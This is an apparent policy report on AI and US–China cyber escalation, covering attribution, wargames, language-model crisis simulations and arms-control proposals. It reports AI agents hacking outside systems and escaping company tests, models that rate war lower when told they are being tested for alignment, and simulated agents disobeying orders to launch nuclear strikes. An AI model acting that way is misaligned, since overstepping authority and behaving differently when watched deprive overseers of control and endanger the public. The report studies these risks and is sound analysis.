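Microsoft's email and other services failed around the world on 11 November 2026. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA had outages the next day. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI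 is raising the stakes*).

AI may have contributed indirectly to one of these outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an NSA system failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. There was also a real attack that month, on an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was responsible. If all this had happened during a blockade of Taiwan, officials would have had to distinguish one intrusion from half a dozen accidents while the public assumed China had caused them all.

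Once investigators know there was an attack, they compare its techniques with those of known groups. The more widely hackers share their tools, the less this comparison helps identify the attacker. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose officials start with a 60% suspicion that China is responsible for an attack. Investigators then find a technique that appears in 80% of Chinese operations and 10% of everyone else's. Out of 100 such attacks, China would be responsible for 60 and would use the technique in 48. Others would be responsible for 40 and would use it in four. China is therefore behind 48 of the 52 attacks that use the technique:

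48 / (48 + 4) ≈ 92%

Now suppose that other hackers adopt the same AI tools and use the technique 60% of the time. They would use it in 24 of their 40 attacks:

48 / (48 + 24) ≈ 67%

| Illustrative case | Suspicion before the evidence | Use by China | Use by others | Suspicion after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive technique | 60% | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Shared AI tools | 60% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
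| Shared AI tools during a blockade | 90% | 80% | 60% | 92% |

The last row may be the most dangerous. Officials who already felt 90% sure because of the blockade would be 92% sure after seeing the evidence. This is the same figure as in the first row, but almost all their confidence would predate the evidence, and a president who heard only "92%" could not tell the two cases apart.

More evidence would help, but it would take time to collect. If officials started at 60% and wanted to be at least 90% sure, they would need only one more clue as strong as the distinctive technique, but seven separate clues as weak as the shared technique. Intercepted messages or a human source could settle the matter sooner, because AI tools do not make those less informative.

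American officials have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it found intruders in its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said the government had "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In a crisis with China today, the real culprit could be another state, such as Iran, which officials suspect of the July 2026 attacks on American water systems (Ferren 2026, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*).

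China could make the same mistake about the United States. The March 2026 strategy encourages American companies to disrupt hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) raises the question of how the government would vet those companies and approve their targets. Chinese officials would probably blame Washington for anything an American company did to a Chinese network during a crisis.

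AI systems that detect attacks could add to officials' false confidence. Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, told Axios that he worried about people relying on such a system until they were "willing to push the Big Red Button". Officials can guard against this by asking how confident they would be if there were no crisis, and by choosing reversible responses until they are sure.

### An effect larger than intended

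A cyberattack may stop more services than the attacker intended. In 2017 Russian hackers released the malicious software NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, reportedly causing more than $10 billion of damage. Acton explains that military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will hit a neighbouring building, but that a cyberattack's unintended effects are harder to predict. Planners need to know how the target connects to other networks, and they usually cannot test the attack realistically in advance.

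An AI agent could also cause an outage that nobody ordered, as Nakasone warned. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed hacks of outside systems by their agents. A state's hacking unit could plausibly have the same problem. Copies of one agent may also share a fault, and if they stopped pumps at 30 utilities on the same night, the accident would look like a coordinated attack.

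The attacking government would then have to decide whether to admit what had happened. An admission might prevent retaliation, but it would confirm the intrusion and help the victim remove the hackers. The victim might also not believe that the damage was accidental. According to an article in War on the Rocks, unintended damage in an already tense situation could prompt an armed response.

A limited attack can also look larger than it is when the target has more than one use. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes how some command, communication and early-warning systems support both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. If China disabled such a system to weaken American conventional forces in a war over Taiwan, officials in Washington might think it was preparing a nuclear strike. American nuclear policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks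 on these systems.

Similarly, if American hackers entered a network that served both China's conventional missiles and its nuclear forces, Chinese leaders might fear that the United States was trying to disarm them. They could disperse their nuclear missiles or issue threats. In the worst case, they might use a nuclear weapon before they lost the ability to do so. An ordinary malfunction could have a similar effect because, as Acton notes, operators might blame hackers for a failure that was their own fault.

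These scenarios are theoretical, and nuclear networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. But hackers could cause escalation even if they failed, because leaders might act on fear alone. The concern exists in China as well as the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) produced a paper on cyber threats to nuclear command through a three-year dialogue with the Shanghai Institute for International Studies.

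Attacks on civilian infrastructure raise a milder version of the problem, because a blackout in a town may also cut power to a nearby air base. Even if the attacker meant only to frighten residents, the Pentagon could regard the blackout as an attack on its aircraft.

Governments could reduce these risks by requiring a person to approve any action that might interrupt a service, and by keeping AI agents out of networks that might serve nuclear forces. These limits would slow their hackers somewhat, and the hackers may not know that a network serves nuclear forces until they are inside it.

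### Pressure to strike before access is lost

A government that expects war and thinks defenders will soon find its hidden access has a reason to attack now. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel, wrote in a Chinese military journal that they expected cyberspace to be among the earliest and most destabilising areas of a conflict, because cyberattacks may be most useful early on.

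The government that finds the intruder may also want to strike first to stop an attack it believes is coming. According to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, the 2026 American strategy prioritises disrupting adversaries before they can act. Beijing would probably not accept such an operation as self-defence. China Daily reported that China's Foreign Ministry objected in December 2025 when Japan adopted a policy of pre-emptive cyber defence.

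AI could increase this pressure by helping defenders find intruders faster. In another invented example, a state's access to a network has an 80% chance of surviving each week, and so about a 51% chance of lasting three weeks. If better detection cuts the weekly chance to 50%, the three-week chance falls to about 13%. Commanders who could once have waited for diplomats to negotiate might then advise attacking at once.

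The pressure to use access before losing it is weaker if a state has access to many networks or can easily get in again. AI makes new break-ins easier, so it could also give commanders less reason to hurry. Losing access to one water utility would give a state little reason to start a war, so the pressure probably matters most for access that takes years to gain and is hard to replace, such as a position inside a military command system.

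Removing intruders during a crisis protects the utilities but may persuade the rival to use whatever access it has left. It is therefore safest to remove intruders before a crisis begins.

### A hypothetical crisis over a blockade of Taiwan

The events in this example are invented. Neither government wants a war with the other when they begin.

Beijing announces that its navy and coast guard will stop ships bound for Taiwan. It calls this law enforcement, partly to give Washington a reason not to fight. The US president has to decide whether to challenge the blockade, and orders ships and supplies toward the region without saying what they will do there.

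On the third day, the power fails in an American port city that handles military cargo. Water pressure drops because the pumps have no electricity. Staff restore part of the supply by hand within hours, but they find signs of an intruder who may have been in the network for years. Nobody knows whether the intruder caused the blackout.

The president must now decide what to tell the public. Blaming China would be hard to take back, but saying nothing would let rumours spread. CISA is supposed to coordinate the domestic response, but CSIS points out that the agency lacks clear authority to direct other departments. The Energy Department, the FBI and the Pentagon might each give the president a different account. The president says the cause is under investigation and lets the ships continue.

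If China's leaders ordered the blackout, they must decide whether to cause another. If they did not, they need to find out whether a military unit, an intelligence service or a contractor did it without permission, and anyone responsible has a reason to lie. Beijing denies involvement, but it would have done so in either case, so Washington learns very little from the denial.

By the fifth day, American intelligence officials think there is a two-in-three chance that China was responsible. Some advisers want to wait, while others want to cut the power at a Chinese naval port, which they call a proportionate response. The president compromises by approving a cyber operation, which American officials regard as defensive, against the computers that the suspected hackers use.

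Those computers share a network with Chinese military communications, which also fail. Chinese leaders now have to judge whether the operation was a limited reply or the start of a larger attack. Some generals want to disperse missiles in case the United States strikes next, but American satellites would detect the movement. Other officials warn that American utilities are removing Chinese intruders every day, so any access China does not use this week may be gone next week.

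If Beijing uses that access, several American cities lose power and some hospital patients die. Washington would then have to decide how to respond to those deaths, and might no longer care much who caused the first blackout. Under the standard Koh described in 2012, it could argue that China had used force. A strike on the bases China uses to direct the hackers would be much easier to justify at home. If Washington launched one, Beijing would have to decide how to respond to an attack on its own territory.

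Either government could have stopped the escalation earlier. Beijing could have treated the failure of its communications as a limited reply, repaired them and paused the blockade while the two sides talked. A defence telephone line has connected the two governments since 2008, but Buchanan and Cunningham found in 2020 that the governments had no line dedicated to military cyber incidents.

Washington could have waited for the engineers, who might report on the ninth day that a hurried software update caused the blackout and that the intruder had done nothing. But if China did cause the blackout to slow American forces, a president who held the ships in port until the engineers finished would have given Beijing the delay it wanted.

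## What past incidents, wargames and surveys show about escalation

No American or Chinese leader has had to respond to a deadly cyberattack by the other country during a military crisis, so researchers have studied milder incidents, surveyed people about hypothetical ones, and studied wargames played by people and AI models. Most of the evidence about people points to restraint, but little of it comes from situations as dangerous as a blockade of Taiwan.

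### Records of past incidents

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers 433 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and three colleagues described its second version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. They relied on public reports, left out criminal attacks, and graded each incident from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass death).

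Espionage made up 61% of the incidents, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage to systems about 11%. The researchers placed 115 incidents at level 4, only a few at levels 5 and 6, and none higher.

Victims made concessions in 2.8% of the incidents, down from 4.5% of the 266 in the previous version. Both percentages equal about 12 concessions, so the 167 incidents the researchers added included almost none. This is good evidence that cyberattacks rarely coerce their victims, but it doesn't measure escalation. The researchers' summary gives no figure for how often victims responded more severely.

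The Cato Institute study, by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, found that cyberattacks neither deterred nor provoked further attacks, according to The Washington Post. A count of cyberattacks that followed other cyberattacks would miss responses outside cyberspace. After a destructive Iranian cyberattack in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause and expelled Iran's diplomats.

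A newer dataset gives a very different impression. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) classed 33 cases as escalatory and 15 as not, which puts escalation at 69% of eligible cases. They judged six others ineligible. However, they counted campaigns that grew more intense while staying below armed conflict, whereas much of the earlier research looked for military crises or war. Both findings could be right, because a hacking campaign can intensify for years without leading to armed conflict.

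The record also becomes much weaker as attacks become more serious. As far as anyone knows, none of the 433 incidents started a war. If each had the same independent chance p of starting one, the probability of seeing no wars would be:

(1 − p)^433

If the risk of war per incident (p) were above about 0.7%, the chance of seeing no war would be below 5%, so a higher risk is hard to reconcile with the record. But most of these incidents were spying or brief disruption. If, for illustration, only 10 were serious attacks on infrastructure, the absence of war would be strong evidence only against a risk above about 26% per attack. The dataset has no incidents at level 7 or above, so it gives no upper limit on the risk from an attack that severe.

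### Surveys of the public

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that the public was less likely to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects, according to Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin in *Responding to Uncertainty*. If officials share this attitude, a blackout caused by hackers would be less likely to start a war than an identical blackout caused by a bomb.

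Hedgecock and Sukin ran a survey experiment and argue that secrecy affects support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage does. They say support depends on how certain the government is about who was responsible and how soon it finds out. Slow investigations might therefore give leaders some protection from public anger, but less during a blockade, when many people would have made up their minds before investigators reported.

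The public's restraint also weakens as the harm grows. In a conjoint experiment, Leal and Musgrave (2023) gave Americans hypothetical cyberattacks that varied in several ways at once. Respondents generally favoured retaliation in kind, but became more willing to escalate as economic damage and deaths increased. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) noted that the attacker's identity also mattered a great deal.

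Deaths also mattered in an earlier experiment. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in several countries television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation. The public could therefore press a president much harder to retaliate for a power cut that killed hospital patients than for one that inconvenienced a city.

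Voters may also accept a fairly mild response. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* reports a separate survey experiment in which Shandler asked people to judge a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. He argues that even a minor cyberattack can satisfy voters who expect a forceful response, which lets the president avoid a military strike. This would reduce the risk of war only if the other government also regarded the attack as minor.

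Members of the public answer these surveys within minutes, with no classified briefing and no troops at risk, so their answers are better evidence of the political pressure on leaders than of what leaders would do.

### Wargames

Wargames come closer to real decisions because players must respond to one another. Jensen and co-authors ran crisis games and then gave a similar choice to 800 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About 52% of those respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose to escalate with offensive cyber operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). In the games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

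This is encouraging, but the players representing Beijing acted on their own idea of how Chinese leaders think. A Chinese leader who had already begun a blockade would also have more to lose by waiting.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger game, in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states to test how cyber operations might affect nuclear war. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable. One theory was that teams would use their nuclear weapons early if they feared losing control of them.

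Fear of being hacked gave the wargame's players no immediate incentive to launch first, though it encouraged some to delegate or automate launch authority. Schneider and her co-authors considered overconfidence a greater danger, because teams that trusted their own cyber access were drawn to more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If AI made hackers' access more reliable, it could make leaders bolder in the same way.

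Schneider has also tried to place cyber operations on the "escalation ladder", a ranking of hostile acts from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) puts operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom, beside sanctions and spying, but the position of operations that cause violence or threaten nuclear command systems is uncertain. The United States wants other governments to treat its own routine hacking as minor and an attack on American infrastructure as grave. Schneider calls this a threshold problem because the United States needs them to accept both rules at once.

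### Why states have held back

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. In their view, most effects are limited and temporary, so the victim has less need to respond at once. Attribution is often slow, which gives diplomats time. Hackers who disrupt a network may also lose a valuable source of intelligence, so a government has a reason to keep spying instead.

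The Lonergans expect more danger when a government thinks an operation threatens its conventional or nuclear forces, or that an invasion is about to follow. Chinese access to a utility that serves an American air base could be such a case during a crisis.

Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma" is a more technical explanation. Hackers want to act quickly, cause a strong effect and keep control of the result, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. A hurried team has less time to learn how a target works, so it may achieve little or cause unintended damage. Careful preparation improves control but can take years. NotPetya had a very strong effect, but its makers could not confine it to Ukraine.

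Jason Healey and Robert Jervis suggest that cyberattacks can calm a dispute by giving leaders a way to respond without using troops. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, they argue that this effect could reverse in a serious crisis, when even a small cyberattack might look like the first move in a war.

Each of these explanations fits the peacetime record, so it is hard to tell which is right. Better tools could end the restraint if governments held back because cyberattacks were weak, but might change much less if governments held back because they feared a military response.

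There is even less evidence about escalation during a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers has involved cyber operations. The Atlantic Council has also published an argument that there is good evidence of restraint in day-to-day competition but none in such crises. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still called cyber escalation one of the most debated questions in the field.

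### Whether AI removes these limits

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the limits on cyberattacks come mainly from the people who carry them out. A human team can watch only so many targets and build only so many tools. An AI system could follow changes at many targets and find new ways in as defenders closed old ones. A government could then reveal one of its tools as a threat without losing much, because the system would soon replace it.

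The premise with the best evidence is that AI speeds up break-ins, since both controlled tests and the campaigns of autumn 2026 support it. There is far less evidence that AI makes disruption stronger or easier to control. The paper includes its own assessment of campaigns by three countries:

| Requirement for a strategic weapon | Russia | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Not observed | Emerging | Demonstrated |
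| Intensity | Emerging | Emerging | Demonstrated |
| Control | Not observed | Not observed | Emerging |

In the Chinese case, hackers used Claude at nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations, which Anthropic judged to be intelligence collection. Bahrami and colleagues count months of access as emerging "speed", but such access is not evidence that the hackers could cause an outage on demand.

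The Israeli attacks on Iran's filling stations are more impressive examples. One disabled about 80% of the stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. The attackers reportedly spared some stations and warned emergency services in advance. This suggests that a skilled team can cause widespread disruption while limiting the harm, which is evidence against a strict version of Maschmeyer's trilemma.

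It is weak evidence about AI, however, because the first attack came a year before ChatGPT's release and the paper does not show that AI was necessary for the second. The paper also uses "control" to mean the ability to repeat an attack and change a rival's behaviour, whereas Maschmeyer is concerned with whether hackers can contain its effects. Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour.

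They acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign that relied on AI, and that their comparison of attack and recovery speeds needs data from real infrastructure. There is not yet a publicly known case of the main step, from faster break-ins to lasting and controllable disruption.

Even if AI weakens the restraints on escalation, it would not weaken them all equally. Hackers who could easily regain access to a network would worry less about losing a source of intelligence, so they might disrupt it more readily. But identifying the attacker could take longer as more groups used the same tools, which might give leaders more time before they retaliated.

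### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate a crisis hundreds of times with AI models in place of officials, which would be far too expensive with people. The newest study, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the models react as people do by having OpenAI's GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run on people. One experiment measured how readily participants assume that a harmful military event was deliberate, an assumption officials might also make after an unexplained blackout.

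The model matched the general pattern of human results in all three experiments on individuals. For groups, it produced effects in the same direction as the human results in five of six comparisons, but its estimates of their size could be wrong. In the original human experiments, talking to peers or advisers did not significantly reduce the biases. A president's advisers might therefore share a mistaken suspicion instead of correcting it.

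Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 scenarios 10 times with and 10 times without a sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values, for 12,800 judgements in all. The average score was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it.

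All 20 models became less willing to fight after the added sentence. The chance of success had been the biggest influence on 17 of them, but civilian casualties became the biggest influence on 12. A model that seems peaceful in a safety test may therefore give more aggressive advice elsewhere. The scores are not probabilities of war, and the scenarios had few details.

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It collected about 380,000 answers by giving eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording, and asking each question five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

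The country a model advised affected its choices more than the wording did. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers, and those advising the United States did so in about 10%. The difference may not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. The options included no cyberattacks, so the study is about willingness to escalate in general.

Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

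*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four simulations, one of which was a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so the design of the exercise may have caused some of the escalation.

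The most alarming results come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which its actions reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident built into the game made its chosen action more severe. It used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing.

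Payne's rates are higher than the figure of under 2% in Jensen and colleagues' study partly because Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and from Payne's game, in which losing a territorial contest meant defeat.

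Earlier studies also found that AI models can escalate simulated conflicts. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that some simulated agents disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in simulations that included cyberattacks and invasions. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options.

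These simulations are only indirect evidence about human leaders. A model learns from text about past crises, including fiction and military theory, but unlike a leader, it does not risk dying in a nuclear exchange or losing an election. A real president also depends on officials who may object, delay or leak. Most of these studies used models that AI companies have since replaced, so the rates they report may not hold even for current models.

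The results are more useful for judging the risk of asking models for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but staff could still use a model to prepare the options. Jensen and colleagues found that in 24% of escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different.

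## Agreements and practices that could limit escalation

No treaty limits cyberattacks between the United States and China. The two governments have accepted some voluntary rules, set up a few lines of communication and, in 2026, agreed to talk about AI. Each also warns the other against attacks and tries to protect its own utilities.

### The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law. If hackers cut off a city's water, its government can cite this norm when it asks other countries to join in sanctions, without first having to persuade them that water should be off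 limits.

The norm against attacking critical infrastructure has a poor record. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report containing the norm. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blame Russia, whose expert had agreed to the report. There is no public case of the United States or China shutting down a utility in the other country, but fear of retaliation explains that at least as well as the norm does.

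The wording also does not clearly cover what the two governments accuse each other of, since an intruder who gets into a power company's network and waits has not damaged anything. Nor does it clearly cover an AI agent that stops a pump by mistake, because the act was not intentional. A rule against keeping access to these systems would be more useful, but neither government could check that the other was obeying it, since intruders can stay hidden for years.

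### The Obama-Xi accord on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a narrow agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage.

Chinese hacking of American companies declined around the time of the accord. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp drop in break-ins by groups it believed were based in China. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. Xi was also reorganising the military and fighting corruption in it, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit.

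The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord. The next month, US prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security in a long campaign of theft from companies in at least a dozen countries. The accord may have changed China's behaviour for two or three years, or it may have coincided with a change that was already under way.

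The success of the agreement on commercial cyber theft would be hard to repeat with pre-positioning. Companies have a strong reason to check whether their designs have been stolen, and China could give up some commercial theft without weakening its military. Access to a port's power supply is harder to detect and more valuable in a war.

### Military hotlines

A hotline lets one government ask about an incident, or deny having ordered it, before the other responds. Its main weakness is that the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his US counterpart. China had also suspended several military talks in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. A hotline may therefore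 be unavailable in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would matter most.

Some Chinese strategists think reliable hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. The concern makes some sense, but it is weaker for cyber incidents, because neither side can see what happened as easily as it can see a ship or aircraft.

The two governments have recently tried to improve military communication. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels.

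In mid-November, the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were holding up talks on the memorandum. The negotiators hoped for a result before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of that meeting did not mention a signing.

### Talks on AI

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation on AI followed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The trade board they created at the same summit will not help much with cyber risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says it appears to leave AI, military technology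 and critical infrastructure "outside the room".

In September the United States and China added a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

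Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

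The channel could help with some accidents. If a Chinese contractor's AI agent stopped the pumps at an American water company without orders, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington quickly. But Beijing may be unwilling to do so, because the warning would confirm the intrusion. The two governments will probably find it easier to report models that escape from a company's tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they hacked Hugging Face, because those reports would not reveal spying.

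### Human approval before an attack

Keeping a person in charge of attacks could prevent an AI system from accidentally starting or widening a conflict. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

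The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it did not mention a military agreement. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

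As Bessent described it, the pledge would allow most of the cyber operations that worry American and Chinese officials. Breaking into a utility may not count as a "major military operation", especially if an intelligence service or a contractor does it. The word "involved" is also weak, because the hackers who used Claude in 2025 could have said that humans were involved even though they left most of the work to it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities.

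A more useful rule would let machines block an attack on their own network but require a person to approve any action that could disrupt someone else's. Edward Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He warned that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so an automatic response could hit an innocent party. Snowden's account of the program is the only public one, but the danger he described is real, since groups such as Volt Typhoon have worked through routers in American homes.

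An officer who approves an AI system's actions also needs time to think. With 200 actions to approve an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each and will probably accept whatever the system recommends. A government could instead require approval only for the few actions that might stop a service, and have a second official review them.

Neither government can easily verify the other's promise to require an approval step. The step is a few lines of software that operators can remove in minutes, so inspectors would not know what the system did after they left. Showing inspectors records of past operations would reveal targets and methods, and a government could falsify the records.

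Verification matters less for a promise to require human approval of cyberattacks than for a limit on AI models' capabilities, because leaders have their own reasons to want control. A US president would not want an AI system to start a war by mistake, whatever Beijing does. The promise is most likely to fail in a fast-moving conflict, if commanders think they will lose access to the enemy's networks while waiting for approval.

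### Threats, sanctions and indictments

Besides threatening retaliation, the United States sanctions companies that work for Chinese intelligence and indicts individual hackers. Sanctions block the companies from dealing with American banks, and indictments put the accused at risk of arrest when they travel abroad. In July 2025, police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. Most of the people charged stay in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

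The 2015 accord is the best evidence that such pressure can work. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers the year before and was preparing sanctions when China sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

Pressure has done much less to stop pre-positioning. Volt Typhoon kept working through a new relay system after the FBI took down its old one. Public exposure helped victims find the intruders and forced the group to spend time on concealment, but there is no sign that it persuaded Beijing to give up the access. China might have done more without these measures, but nobody can observe the attacks that deterrence prevented.

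Washington has also been reluctant to impose some penalties. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce. The decision may have been sensible, but Beijing has less reason to fear sanctions that Washington will give up for trade.

If the United States threatened to answer a blackout with another blackout, American hackers would need access to Chinese power companies in advance to act quickly. That would give Beijing another reason to keep its own access in the United States. Sanctions and expulsions of diplomats do not require such access, and a government can reverse them if it learns that it blamed the wrong country.

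### Running plants by hand and restoring service

Resilience means being able to keep a service going during an attack or restore it soon afterwards. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. If an attacker cut power to a port to delay ships for two days, a recovery that fast would limit the delay to about six hours.

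A quick recovery also makes retaliation less urgent. If hospitals keep their power and water, fewer people die, and the public is less likely to demand a military response. CSIS argues that a country that can get through the first days of a large attack gains time to decide how to respond. During that time, investigators might find that officials suspected the wrong country or that there was no attack.

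Governments can prepare for the confusion a cyberattack would cause as well as the outage itself. CSIS proposes a physical operations centre where CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military and local officials would work together, because an attack might disrupt their phones and email. It also wants more companies to join Cyber Storm, the national exercise that CISA runs every two years. In most cases, companies do not have to cooperate with the government.

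Manual operation has limits. Ukraine's engineers were used to working by hand, but a heavily automated utility may have too few staff to visit every site, particularly if many fail at once. Staff also forget procedures they never practise, and repeated attacks could exhaust a utility that had coped well with the first. Manual operation would not help a bank with corrupted records, which would need clean backups and a tested way to rebuild its accounts.

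Greater resilience could also make the United States more willing to fight for Taiwan, because it would fear Chinese cyberattacks less. China would not welcome that, but training American water operators to run pumps by hand does not threaten China's water supply. The United States can therefore improve resilience without an agreement, and without giving China the same reason to respond that new hacking tools would.

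### Proposals to slow frontier development

Slowing the development of the most capable models could give utilities and software makers more time to fix flaws before attackers get better tools for finding them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

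In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under these rules, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

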